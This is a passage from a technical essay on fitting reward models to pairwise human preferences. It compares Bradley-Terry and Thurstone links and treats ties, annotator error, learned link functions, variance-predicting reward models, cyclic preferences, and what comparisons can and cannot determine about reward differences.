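| 70% | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.83 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | no finite value |

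The reward difference that corresponds to a 99% preference is 5.4 times as large as the one for a 70% preference under Bradley-Terry, but 4.4 times as large under Thurstone. Someone who reads reward differences as amounts of value would therefore judge the relative worth of the two improvements differently depending on which noise distribution they assumed.

In principle, choice data could show which formula fits better. Suppose judges pick A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, 3 × 3 = 9, and predicts 90.0% for A over C. Thurstone adds the differences, 0.674 + 0.674 = 1.349, and predicts 91.1%. With 3,000 judgments of A against C, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.55 percentage points, so the gap of 1.1 points is about two standard errors. That is roughly the minimum for telling the formulas apart if the two 75% rates are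 known. If we have to estimate them too, we need about 5,500 judgments of each of the three pairs. Reward modeling usually collects only one judgment per pair, which is too few to test the formulas on a single chain like this one, but a developer can still pool thousands of different pairs and test the predictions as a group.

The two fitted models are therefore usually very similar in practice, as Hamilton and colleagues report. They differ in the tails. With 95% steps instead of 75% steps, Bradley-Terry predicts that judges will pick C over A in 0.28% of cases, or 1 in 362, while Thurstone predicts 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. In 3,000 judgments, we would expect about eight such upsets under Bradley-Terry and one or two under Thurstone.

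### Random answers

Upsets in lopsided pairs often come from people misreading the question or clicking the wrong button, rather than from noise in perceived value. If 1% of answers were coin flips, they would produce upsets in 0.5% of judgments, which is more than either formula predicts for the chain of 95% steps. The choice between Gumbel and normal noise would then hardly matter for such pairs.

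Christiano and colleagues built this into their link. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, on the grounds that people make mistakes at a constant rate that doesn't fall to zero when the right answer is obvious. The choice probability becomes

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 σ(Δ)

and always stays between 5% and 95%. This has a useful effect on training. When an annotator picks the output that the reward model scores 10 lower, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is 10, and it keeps growing as the gap widens. With random answers in the formula the loss never exceeds −ln 0.05 = 3.0, so a single slip can't drag the scores very far.

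Assuming an error rate makes large differences hard to measure, because a difference of 5 predicts a choice rate of 94.4% and a difference of 10 predicts 95.0%. If the assumed rate is too high, the formula can't fit pairs on which people strongly agree. A 99% choice rate, for example, is above the 95% ceiling, so the fit pushes the difference up without limit. The assumption makes most sense for hurried annotators, and a developer can check the rate by including some pairs with an obvious answer.

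### Ties

A link with two outcomes cannot represent a tie. Developers often discard tied pairs or, worse, keep them and label one answer as the winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a widely used version of the UltraFeedback dataset, in which two answers describe the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois. Both say she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a quality score of 8.5. The answers present the facts in a different order, and one ends with a line stating 95% confidence. The dataset marks that answer as preferred, so a model trained on the pair learns to favour it for no reason.

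There are two standard ways to add a third outcome, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, derive training losses from both. Rao and Kupper's model (1967) supposes that judges can't perceive small differences. A must come out ahead by more than a threshold α before the judge picks it:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α), P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α), and the rest are ties

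Davidson's model (1970) instead keeps the odds of A against B at e^Δ when ties are excluded. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Both models have a parameter that controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set it so that two equally good outputs tie half the time, which gives α = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

| Δ | Rao-Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
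|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 0.85 | 43.8% / 43.7% / 12.5% | 36.6% / 47.8% / 15.6% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 11.4% / 1.6% | 66.8% / 29.8% / 3.3% |

The choice between Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's affects what a developer's estimate means when ties are ignored. Suppose A's true reward exceeds B's by 0.85, and the developer drops the ties and fits Bradley-Terry to the remaining choices. If judges behave as Davidson assumed, the fit returns 0.85. If they declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold, as Rao and Kupper assumed, it returns 1.25, because a larger share of B's would-be wins than of A's become ties. Christiano and colleagues instead counted a tie as half a choice for each side when people marked two clips as equally good. That method underestimates the difference, returning 0.65 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.42, half the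 true difference, under Davidson's.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of tied pairs on DPO in two translation tasks and one summarization task. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO with a nominal winner, performance fell on all three tasks and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. Adding the same pairs as ties, with either tie model, avoided the drop in performance. This is because the loss pulls Δ towards zero when a pair is labelled as a tie, but pushes it up when the pair has a nominal winner.

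Guo and colleagues adapted Rao and Kupper's model in a similar way. On Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, including when the training data had no ties. They suggest that the threshold makes training more robust to noisy labels. That may be right, but the gain doesn't necessarily show that judges have a threshold, because the loss for a pair with a winner is −ln σ(Δ − α), which takes a larger gap to reach the same value as DPO's loss.

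### Learning the link from the data

If no formula is obviously right, we can try to estimate the curve along with the scores. We only see choice rates, not the differences behind them, but chains of comparisons let us work out how some differences relate. If judges pick A over B as often as they pick B over C, and the same noise applies to every pair, then the two gaps are equal whatever the curve's shape. The gap between A and C is therefore twice as large, and we can use how often judges pick A over C to estimate the curve's height at twice the distance.

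In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) proves a theorem based on this idea. With at least three outputs per prompt and a rich enough set of comparisons, preference data determine the rewards up to one positive multiplier and a separate constant for each prompt, even when the link is unknown. In the terms of the first section, reward differences within and across prompts then lie on an interval scale. The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every prompt and every output, which the strange answer C above violates. The scale also measures how easily judges tell outputs apart, so a spelling mistake that everybody notices still counts as a big difference.

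Kallus aims to train a policy, which doesn't require knowing the missing multiplier. Instead of setting the weight β, the developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, so doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also does reinforcement learning from preferences without a known link, and warns that the loss from wrongly assuming Bradley-Terry could be considerable.

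Yamasaki has a more hands-on method for scores and predictions:

1. Fit the scores with the logistic curve, as usual.
2. Sort all the pairs by their fitted difference and look at the observed win rates. Wherever the rate falls although the difference rises, merge the neighbouring pairs and use their average. Joining up the results gives a curve that never goes down.
3. Refit the scores with the new curve, and repeat if it helps.

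Yamasaki tested this on artificial tournaments in which the true link had much heavier tails than the logistic. The learned link usually predicted unseen matches better, and the correlation between the fitted ranking and actual results (Kendall's tau) rose by about 0.01 (from roughly 0.79 to 0.80 with 50 players). One update of the curve was usually enough. Further rounds began to fit the noise, so Yamasaki chose the number of rounds by cross-validation.

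On real results from the 20 football clubs of the English Premier League and from 30 baseball teams, the learned link predicted better only when there was little training data. In the artificial tournaments, gains of that kind came from reducing overfitting in the scores, not from a better curve. On results from 457 men's tennis players, the learned link predicted better across a wider range of training sizes. Tennis is the closest of the three sports to reward modeling because only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs of players had met, but each player still faces many more opponents than the number of other outputs an output is compared with.

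A learned curve can give an output a 0% chance of being preferred, and the usual logarithmic loss becomes infinite if that output is preferred even once. The curve can also stay at 50% over a range of score differences, so that outputs with different scores count as tied. Yamasaki regards the ties as an advantage, because the model doesn't rank outputs where the data can't support a ranking. For reward modeling, a learned curve seems worth using when there are several comparisons among the same outputs and the logistic curve visibly misses the observed rates. Without such comparisons, there is little data to fit the curve to.

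### Reward models that predict a variance

The mean-and-variance reward models from the previous section can account for the strange answer C because they give each output its own variance. But comparisons don't determine the mean and the variance.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify two changes that leave every choice probability the same. The first, adding a constant to all the means, is harmless and also applies to Bradley-Terry. The second is multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 give the same 92% probability as means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 5. Bradley-Terry avoids this second problem only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance. Thurstone avoided it by using one specimen's standard deviation as the unit,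 but that works only if the other specimens are compared with it, directly or through a chain of comparisons. Judges don't compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt could have its own multiplier. If the predicted standard deviation is 2 for an answer to a cooking question and 1 for an answer to a tax question, we may not be able to tell which answer divides people more.

Fang and colleagues add a second kind of data. For some outputs they record whether the quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to sorting the outputs into bad, normal and good. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the two probabilities (the points where Φ reaches them), then

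s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, an output that clears the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. An output that clears them 97.7% and 2.3% of the time also has a mean of 0, but its spread is 0.5. The two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and the spread. Because the thresholds are the same for all prompts, means and spreads can be compared across prompts.

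The datasets had no such labels, so Fang and colleagues made them with either an existing reward model called Skywork or a DeepSeek model acting as a judge. They then trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. The results below are for a small Llama model trained on the MultiPref data. They show accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better output.

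| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares as labels | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Two anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 56.3% |
| Two anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

The gain on RewardBench is large, but there is none for this dataset on PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences. With HelpSteer3 data, the Skywork anchors raised PPE-P accuracy from 60.9% to 63.0%. Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies and scored the outputs with a larger reward model. The policy trained with the unanchored variance model soon got worse, while the one trained with the anchored model stayed good.

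I̶t is fair to ask how much of this comes from solving the equations and how much from copying a stronger model's opinions.

An external reward model gives the same output the same label every time, so its labels contain no information about how much people's opinions of that output vary. The predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated without the anchors, but adding the anchors made that correlation much weaker.

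Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use comparisons alone. Their model draws each score from a normal distribution and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the draws. The fixed amount of noise in the logistic part sets the unit in principle but barely does so in practice, because doubling every mean and widening every distribution to match gives almost the same choice probabilities. The model's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 84.8% for an average of five Bradley-Terry models. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that the predicted spread alone was a poor measure of uncertainty, since a wide distribution matters less when the means are far apart. They therefore measure how much an output's distribution overlaps with those of other outputs. This overlap doesn't depend on the unit, since it stays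 the same if all means and spreads double.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also drops the normal curve. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and the chance of choosing A is the chance that A's rating exceeds B's. This distribution can have two peaks, one for the people who like an answer and one for those who don't. Labels of good, normal or bad again tie the ratings to absolute quality. They changed average accuracy on three benchmarks by one percentage point or less. This makes sense because picking the better of two outputs doesn't require an absolute scale. A developer has more reason to collect such labels when the spread of ratings will be used, for example to avoid outputs that some people would hate.

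### What no link can repair

Every link so far assumes that outputs have scores and that the higher-scoring output wins more than half the time. Preferences that form a cycle violate this assumption. Suppose a third of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No scores can fit these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

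*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these choice rates to show how a Bradley-Terry fit fails. Each rate of two-thirds requires a difference of ln 2 = 0.69, so the differences around the circle should add up to 2.08, but with any set of scores they add up to zero. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, whereas predicting the true rates would give 0.637. The fit would be the same if the circle ran the other way, because each output's Borda count would still be 50%.

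A larger reward model doesn't help either. Dong and colleagues prove that the part of the loss that looks avoidable comes from two sources, outputs the reward model can't tell apart and circular preferences among outputs it can. A finer representation reduces the first source but may expose more of the second. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the combined loss from both was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

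Distributions of ratings can reproduce mildly circular preferences, much as some trick dice beat each other in a circle. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. All three average 5, so the circle disappears when a developer reduces each distribution to its mean to train a policy.

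Similarity between outputs causes a quieter problem. The derivations above treat the noise on A and the noise on B as independent. Thurstone's full law includes a correlation ρ between them, since a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens at once:

P(A over B) = Φ(Δ / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B))

When two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, whatever the judge thinks of the content applies equally to both, so ρ is close to 1. With spreads of 1 and a true difference of 0.3, the judge would choose the better answer 58% of the time if the noise were independent, but 98% of the time if ρ = 0.99. A developer who assumes independence would infer a difference of 3.0 from the 98% rate, ten times the true value.

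A link function can't correct for this, because its only input is the difference, and here the same difference goes with 58% in one pair and 98% in another. We also can't estimate a correlation for every pair. As Thurstone pointed out, each new choice rate would then add another unknown, so there would always be more unknowns than equations. He thought it safe to assume a correlation of zero for complex specimens such as handwriting. That assumption is much less safe for two samples from one language model, which answer the same prompt and often share whole sentences.

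## Working out how much of a difference the data determine

Even if outputs really have scores and we know the right link function, comparisons may not determine every feature of the scores. If two sets of scores predict exactly the same choices, no amount of data can distinguish them, and any difference between them is a convention.

### What unlimited comparisons fix

If judges always pick the output with the higher score, their comparisons reveal only the order of the scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 0, 1 and 100, so asking more judges cannot show whether the top score is 2 or 100.

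Choices that sometimes go the other way contain more information. If judges follow a known link and we ask often enough to learn the choice probability p, we can run the link backwards and get Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). There is only one answer, because σ never gives the same probability for two different values of Δ. With n independent judgments, the standard error of the estimate is about

1/√(n·p(1 − p))

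If one response wins 70% of 100 judgments, the standard error of the fitted reward difference is 0.22, so a fitted difference of 0.85 is compatible with true values from about 0.4 to 1.3. If it wins 99% of the time, the same precision takes about 2,100 judgments, because the other response rarely wins and we need enough of those wins to estimate their rate.

With more than two outputs, the comparisons also have to link the outputs together. Appendix A of *ResponseRank* cites a condition from 1957 that, however we divide the outputs into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. When this holds, the Bradley-Terry fit is finite and unique up to an added constant. If one group wins every comparison with the other, raising all its scores by the same amount always improves the fit, so no finite scores fit best. If annotators only compare poems with poems and code with code, the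 data don't determine how the two groups' scores relate.

Knowing the link includes knowing the noise level. If judges pick A with probability σ(kΔ) and we don't know k, the data determine only the product kΔ. The unit of Δ is then undetermined, as with the variance models in the previous section. If k varies between prompts, each prompt has its own undetermined unit.

If we don't know the link's shape, we can learn only the sign of Δ from a single pair's choice rate, assuming that equally good outputs split the judges evenly. *Sign-SZPO* uses only this sign, on the grounds that recovering the full reward without knowing the link is difficult or impossible. Kallus's theorem shows how to recover more, but it assumes that the noise is the same for every pair.

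Finally, judges normally compare answers to the same prompt. These comparisons determine rewards only up to a separate constant for each prompt, because the constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's.

| Comparisons, in unlimited supply | What they fix | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free choices | Order | Any increasing transformation |
| Noisy choices, known link and noise level | Differences | One added constant |
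| Noisy choices, known link, one unknown noise level | Ratios of differences | The constant and the unit |
| Noisy choices within prompts only, known link and noise level | Differences within each prompt | A constant for each prompt |
| The same, with an unknown noise level for each prompt | Ratios of differences within each prompt | A constant and a unit for each prompt |

### What has been proved for sequences of actions

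Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove results of this kind for an agent that takes a sequence of actions. Each transition from one state to the next has a reward, and a trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ. For noisy choices, they assume the Bradley-Terry formula applied to returns, with a known noise level. Their theorems say what unlimited comparisons determine:

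- Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur.
- Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the rewards up to "potential shaping" (explained below) and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.
- Noise-free comparisons of fragments always leave the unit open. In some environments they leave nothing else open among possible transitions, while in others they allow any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero.
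- Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories leave at least the unit, potential shaping and unreachable transitions open. Skalse and colleagues did not prove that this list is complete.
- Noise-free preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories leave exactly those three things open.

The result for noisy fragments has no free constant because the fragments include an empty one, whose return is zero. If a judge compares a single transition with the empty fragment, the log-odds of the choice give that transition's reward directly. People who label chatbot answers are never offered the empty fragment, and their data are more like comparisons of whole trajectories, with the prompt as the starting state.

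Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires Φ to be the same at every starting state, so every return shifts by the same amount. If judges only compared trajectories with the same start, Φ could differ between starts. This would again give each prompt a separate constant.

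Noise-free comparisons of fragments can reveal more than the order of rewards, because each fragment is valued by the discounted sum of its rewards. If a judge prefers one transition x to two transitions y in a row, then R(x) is greater than (1 + γ)R(y), which constrains the sizes of the rewards. Comparisons provide no such constraints when the reward model scores each answer once, as a whole.

A judge who makes mistakes can teach us more than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how close two returns are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal how large the differences are, and real people are unlikely to follow the assumed formula perfectly.

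### Pairs that people judge only once

In a typical preference dataset, each pair has one label. The loss for that pair keeps falling as Δ grows, to 0.0067 at Δ = 5 and 0.000045 at Δ = 10. It has no minimum, so maximizing the likelihood alone would increase Δ without limit. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a single label amounts to a target probability of 1, even if the annotator only slightly preferred the chosen answer, and that no finite difference reaches this target.

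Something else has to stop the growth, such as regularization, which penalizes large values. Suppose, for simplicity, that we fit the difference Δ for a single pair directly and add a penalty of (λ/2)Δ² to the loss. The minimum is then where 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ.

| Penalty weight λ | Fitted Δ | Predicted choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

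The annotator made the same choice in all three rows. Stopping training early has a similar effect. If Δ starts at 0 and follows the gradient of the unpenalized loss, it reaches 3 after about 22 units of training time, 4 after 58 and 5 after 152. For an isolated pair, the size of the difference therefore depends on the developer's settings.

The difference can be informative because a reward model doesn't fit each pair in isolation. Suppose the data contain 100 similar pairs, each with a cautious answer and a confident one, and annotators picked the cautious answer in 70 of them. A network that can't distinguish the pairs must give them all the same difference, and the best fit is 0.85. But a network that can memorize every pair could give large positive differences to the 70 and large negative ones to the other 30.

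The appendix to *ResponseRank* also argues that the loss function alone may not recover the true probabilities when every training pair is unique. Neural networks tend to give similar scores to similar outputs, which helps keep the reward differences finite and meaningful.

There is some evidence that this works. On synthetic data with known utilities, *ResponseRank* measured the correlation between the true distances between items and those predicted by an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The correlation was clearly above zero, even when the simulated choices had no noise. Noise-free choices reveal only order, so the distance information in that setting must have come from fitting one smooth function to many items. But the paper also describes strength learned this way as potentially weak and noisy, and develops a method that adds other signals, such as response times.

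### Bradley-Terry as regression

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of their 2024 paper, examines why Bradley-Terry training works with so few comparisons. Estimating separate scores for N answers from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons, but a preference dataset that uses each answer in one comparison has only N/2. For 80,000 answers, N log N is about 900,000, while the dataset has 40,000 comparisons.

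They answer that reward modeling is a regression. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the reward model learns a function from embeddings to scores. A comparison between two answers therefore also affects the scores of answers with similar embeddings, including ones nobody has compared.

In the simplest case the function is linear, and training is a logistic regression on the difference between the two embeddings. Liu and colleagues explain that the data then determine only the weights that affect differences. For instance, if both answers to a prompt are always in the same language, the feature for French cancels out of the difference and its weight could be anything.

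Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons n grows, a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones, and its reward differences approach the true differences over a large part of the embedding space. They assume that:

- each annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison, and the randomness comes from annotators' differing biases, which follow the logistic formula
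- the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding
- few pairs have choice probabilities close to 0% or 100%
- training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

The theorem is reassuring about the method but says little about datasets of realistic size. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error bound for the probabilities shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1+α)b / ((1+α)b + d))

where b measures the smoothness of the reward, α measures how rare extreme probabilities are, and d is the length of the embedding. Liu and colleagues list a length of 4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. With b = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is about −0.001, so halving the bound would take more than 10^300 times as much data. Learning can be much faster than this if the reward depends on only a few features, but then it is the simplicity of the reward that makes the differences reliable.

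The bound for reward differences also contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times as large at a 99% choice probability as at 50%. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare answers with fairly similar rewards.

### A classifier in place of Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, a goal they call order consistency. Since nobody observes the true reward, they train for agreement with the annotators and prove that high agreement implies a mostly correct order.

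The conditions of that proof are strict. With the theorem's two error terms set to ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the reward model must agree with 99.5% of the annotations, and annotators must pick the truly better answer at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees a correct order for a little under 70% of pairs. Annotators who disagree as often as those in the MultiPref data would fall far short of these conditions.

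Order consistency doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun and colleagues instead split each comparison into two examples, a winner and a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers one answer at a time. They use the log-odds that an answer is a winner as its reward. The classifier estimates how likely an answer is to win against a random opponent, much like a Borda count.

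The two methods can rank responses in the same order but give different score differences. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the classifier is trained on 70 wins and 30 losses for A, and it scores A at 0.85 and B at −0.85. The difference is 1.69, twice the Bradley-Terry value, and applying σ to it would predict that 84% of annotators choose A.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model served as the annotator, with simulated errors in 5% to 38% of its labels. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt and checked the golden model's score for that answer.

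Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance declined less as errors increased, and at a fixed moderate error level they did better for every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. These results are useful evidence about picking the best answer, but not about the size of the differences between scores, because any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top.

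### When the right order is enough

As the first section explained, knowing the correct order of the rewards is enough to pick the best of several answers, but not to find the best policy under a KL penalty. The order is also enough to find the best action when each action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, Skalse and colleagues note that even noise-free comparisons, which give only the order, are not enough to find the best policy. Suppose three outcomes score 0, 1 and 3, and an agent can either take the middle one for certain or toss a coin between the worst and the best. The coin toss is worth 1.5 on average, so it beats the certain 1. Taking square roots keeps the order but changes the scores to 0, 1 and 1.73, which lowers the coin toss to 0.87 and makes the certain outcome the better choice.

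The free constant in each prompt's rewards is also a problem even for uses that need only order. Sun and colleagues define order consistency for any two answers, including answers to different prompts, but comparisons within prompts can't establish order across prompts because each prompt has its own constant.

Sun and colleagues suggest that annotators compare answers to different prompts, which led to better reward models in their experiments. The gain was largest when the two answers to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were far apart. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. Sun and colleagues calculate that, if scores are normally distributed, annotators with a certain reliability would label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. The same annotators would label 77.8% of random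 cross-prompt pairs correctly if the variance of average scores between prompts is three times the variance of scores within a prompt.

The simulated annotator could compare any two answers because it had a score for each, but people may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a correct answer about tax.

### Comparing scores across prompts

Developers compare scores across prompts when they filter training data, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of all answers in a collection. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how the free constants affect this choice. It used six existing reward models and 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The answers selected by raw score had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the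 best possible one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed most of each prompt's constant by subtracting the average score of twelve other answers they had generated for the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models. It fell by 0.33, 0.26 and 0.15 points for the three models trained only on pairwise comparisons, and by 0.15, 0.13 and 0.07 points for the three trained on ratings, which do contain information about the level of a prompt's answers.

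So the constants were useful even in models whose training objective did not determine them, probably again because one network scores every prompt. If the network has learned that vague answers lose comparisons, it will tend to give all four answers low scores when all four are vague.

The constants were still far from accurate. Differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer, but only 26% of the variation in human ratings. On HelpSteer2, a successor dataset, they accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores and almost none of the variation in ratings. Fixed score cutoffs also transferred poorly. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

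The usual accuracy tests can't detect errors in the constants because they compare answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. Without the term, the larger model ranked answers within prompts slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%, but the answers it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

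The unit of reward can also differ between prompts. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, studied this in document search, where a language model judged which documents best matched a query. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the judge's preferences separately for each query. Scores for different queries had no common zero, and they had no common unit because the judge could be more decisive about some queries than others.

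To create a shared scale, Schmidt and colleagues asked the judge five yes/no questions about every document. The easiest was whether the topic was clearly related to the query, and the hardest was whether the document treated it in depth. They used item response theory, a method for scoring people who have taken the same test. Here the documents are the test-takers and the five criteria are the questions:

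P(document passes criterion c) = σ(g_c · (t·r + a − h_c))

In this formula, r is the document's Bradley-Terry score, h_c is the difficulty of the criterion, and g_c measures how sharply the criterion separates good documents from bad ones. Both h_c and g_c are the same for all queries. The answers to the five questions determine the shift a and the stretch t for each query. Because t is positive, the shift and stretch never change the ranking of documents within a query.

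The same reward difference means a larger improvement for some queries than for others. The stretch ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries to 2.72 at the 95th. If a document has a 50% chance of passing the criterion "directly answers the question", a document that scores 1 higher for the same query has a 73% chance of passing when the stretch is 0.86 and a 96% chance when it is 2.72.

Schmidt and colleagues compared the scores with 7,080 grades from 46 human annotators, who could not see the scores. The rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before calibration and 0.795 afterwards. Calibration did not change the order within each query, so the whole gain came from the shift and the stretch.

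The annotators answered questions designed to resemble the judge's criteria, which probably helped the calibrated scores. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the same method for chatbot comparisons, but tested it only on document search. The shared unit also comes from the criteria, so equal differences mean equal changes in the log-odds of meeting a given criterion. A developer who wants equal differences to mean equal improvements in value would need criteria that measure value.

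## Measuring strength of preference directly

Nearly every method so far infers reward differences from how often people choose one output over another. Developers can also ask people how strong their preference is, or estimate its strength from how quickly they choose. Both methods require extra data, so they are worth using only if choice rates are a poor measure of strength.

### What choice rates can measure

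Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, worked out when choice probabilities define a scale of differences. Write p(a, b) for the probability that someone chooses a over b. The main condition applies to any four options:

if p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d), then p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d)

This condition must hold on any scale where larger gaps go with higher choice rates, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) is the same inequality as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Conversely, Debreu proved that if the condition holds and the options are fine-grained enough to produce every intermediate probability, there is a scale whose differences have the same order as the choice rates. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The result doesn't depend on the logistic formula.

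There is good evidence that how often people choose an option depends on how much better it is than the alternative. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews experiments in which people tell two stimuli apart more reliably the more the stimuli differ. This is one of the most robust findings in psychology, and it extends to matters of taste, such as favourite colours. In a 1951 experiment, Mosteller and Nogee estimated utilities from the bets that people accepted about half the time. In the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often when its advantage in estimated utility was larger.

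However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also point out that preferences can't be inferred from choice rates without an assumption about the noise. Suppose x seems better to someone by 1 on 60% of occasions, and y seems better by 3 on the other 40%. They choose x more often, although y is better by 0.6 on average. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models exclude this case by assuming symmetric noise.

The other objection is Whitfill and Slocum's example, in which nearly everyone prefers a good answer to one with a spelling mistake, and equally many prefer a good answer to one with dangerous medical advice. Since these two choice rates are equal, Debreu's condition requires the choice rate between the two good answers to match the rate between the two bad ones. If people split evenly between the good answers, they should also split evenly between the misspelled answer and the dangerous one. Presumably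 almost everyone would pick the misspelled one, so no scale of differences fits all four choice rates. A normal preference dataset can't reveal this failure because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

Choice rates measure how easily people can tell which output is better. That ease is a reasonable guide to the size of the difference for bets or shades of brightness, which differ in one main respect. It is a bad guide when the pairs being compared differ in unrelated ways, as pairs from different prompts usually do.

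### Asking which preference is stronger

Developers have four main ways to collect strength.

| Method | What the annotator does | Extra cost | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | Marks a preference as slight or clear | One more click | Some annotators call almost everything clear; clear preferences reverse as often as slight ones |
| Comparing preferences | Decides which of two preferences is stronger | Reading two prompts and four answers | Circular rankings; gaps that don't add up |
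| Response time | Nothing extra | A timer | Times depend mainly on the annotator or the length of the text |
| Willingness to pay | States an amount for the better answer | About 6–10% more time | Amounts fail to predict which improvement the annotator would choose |

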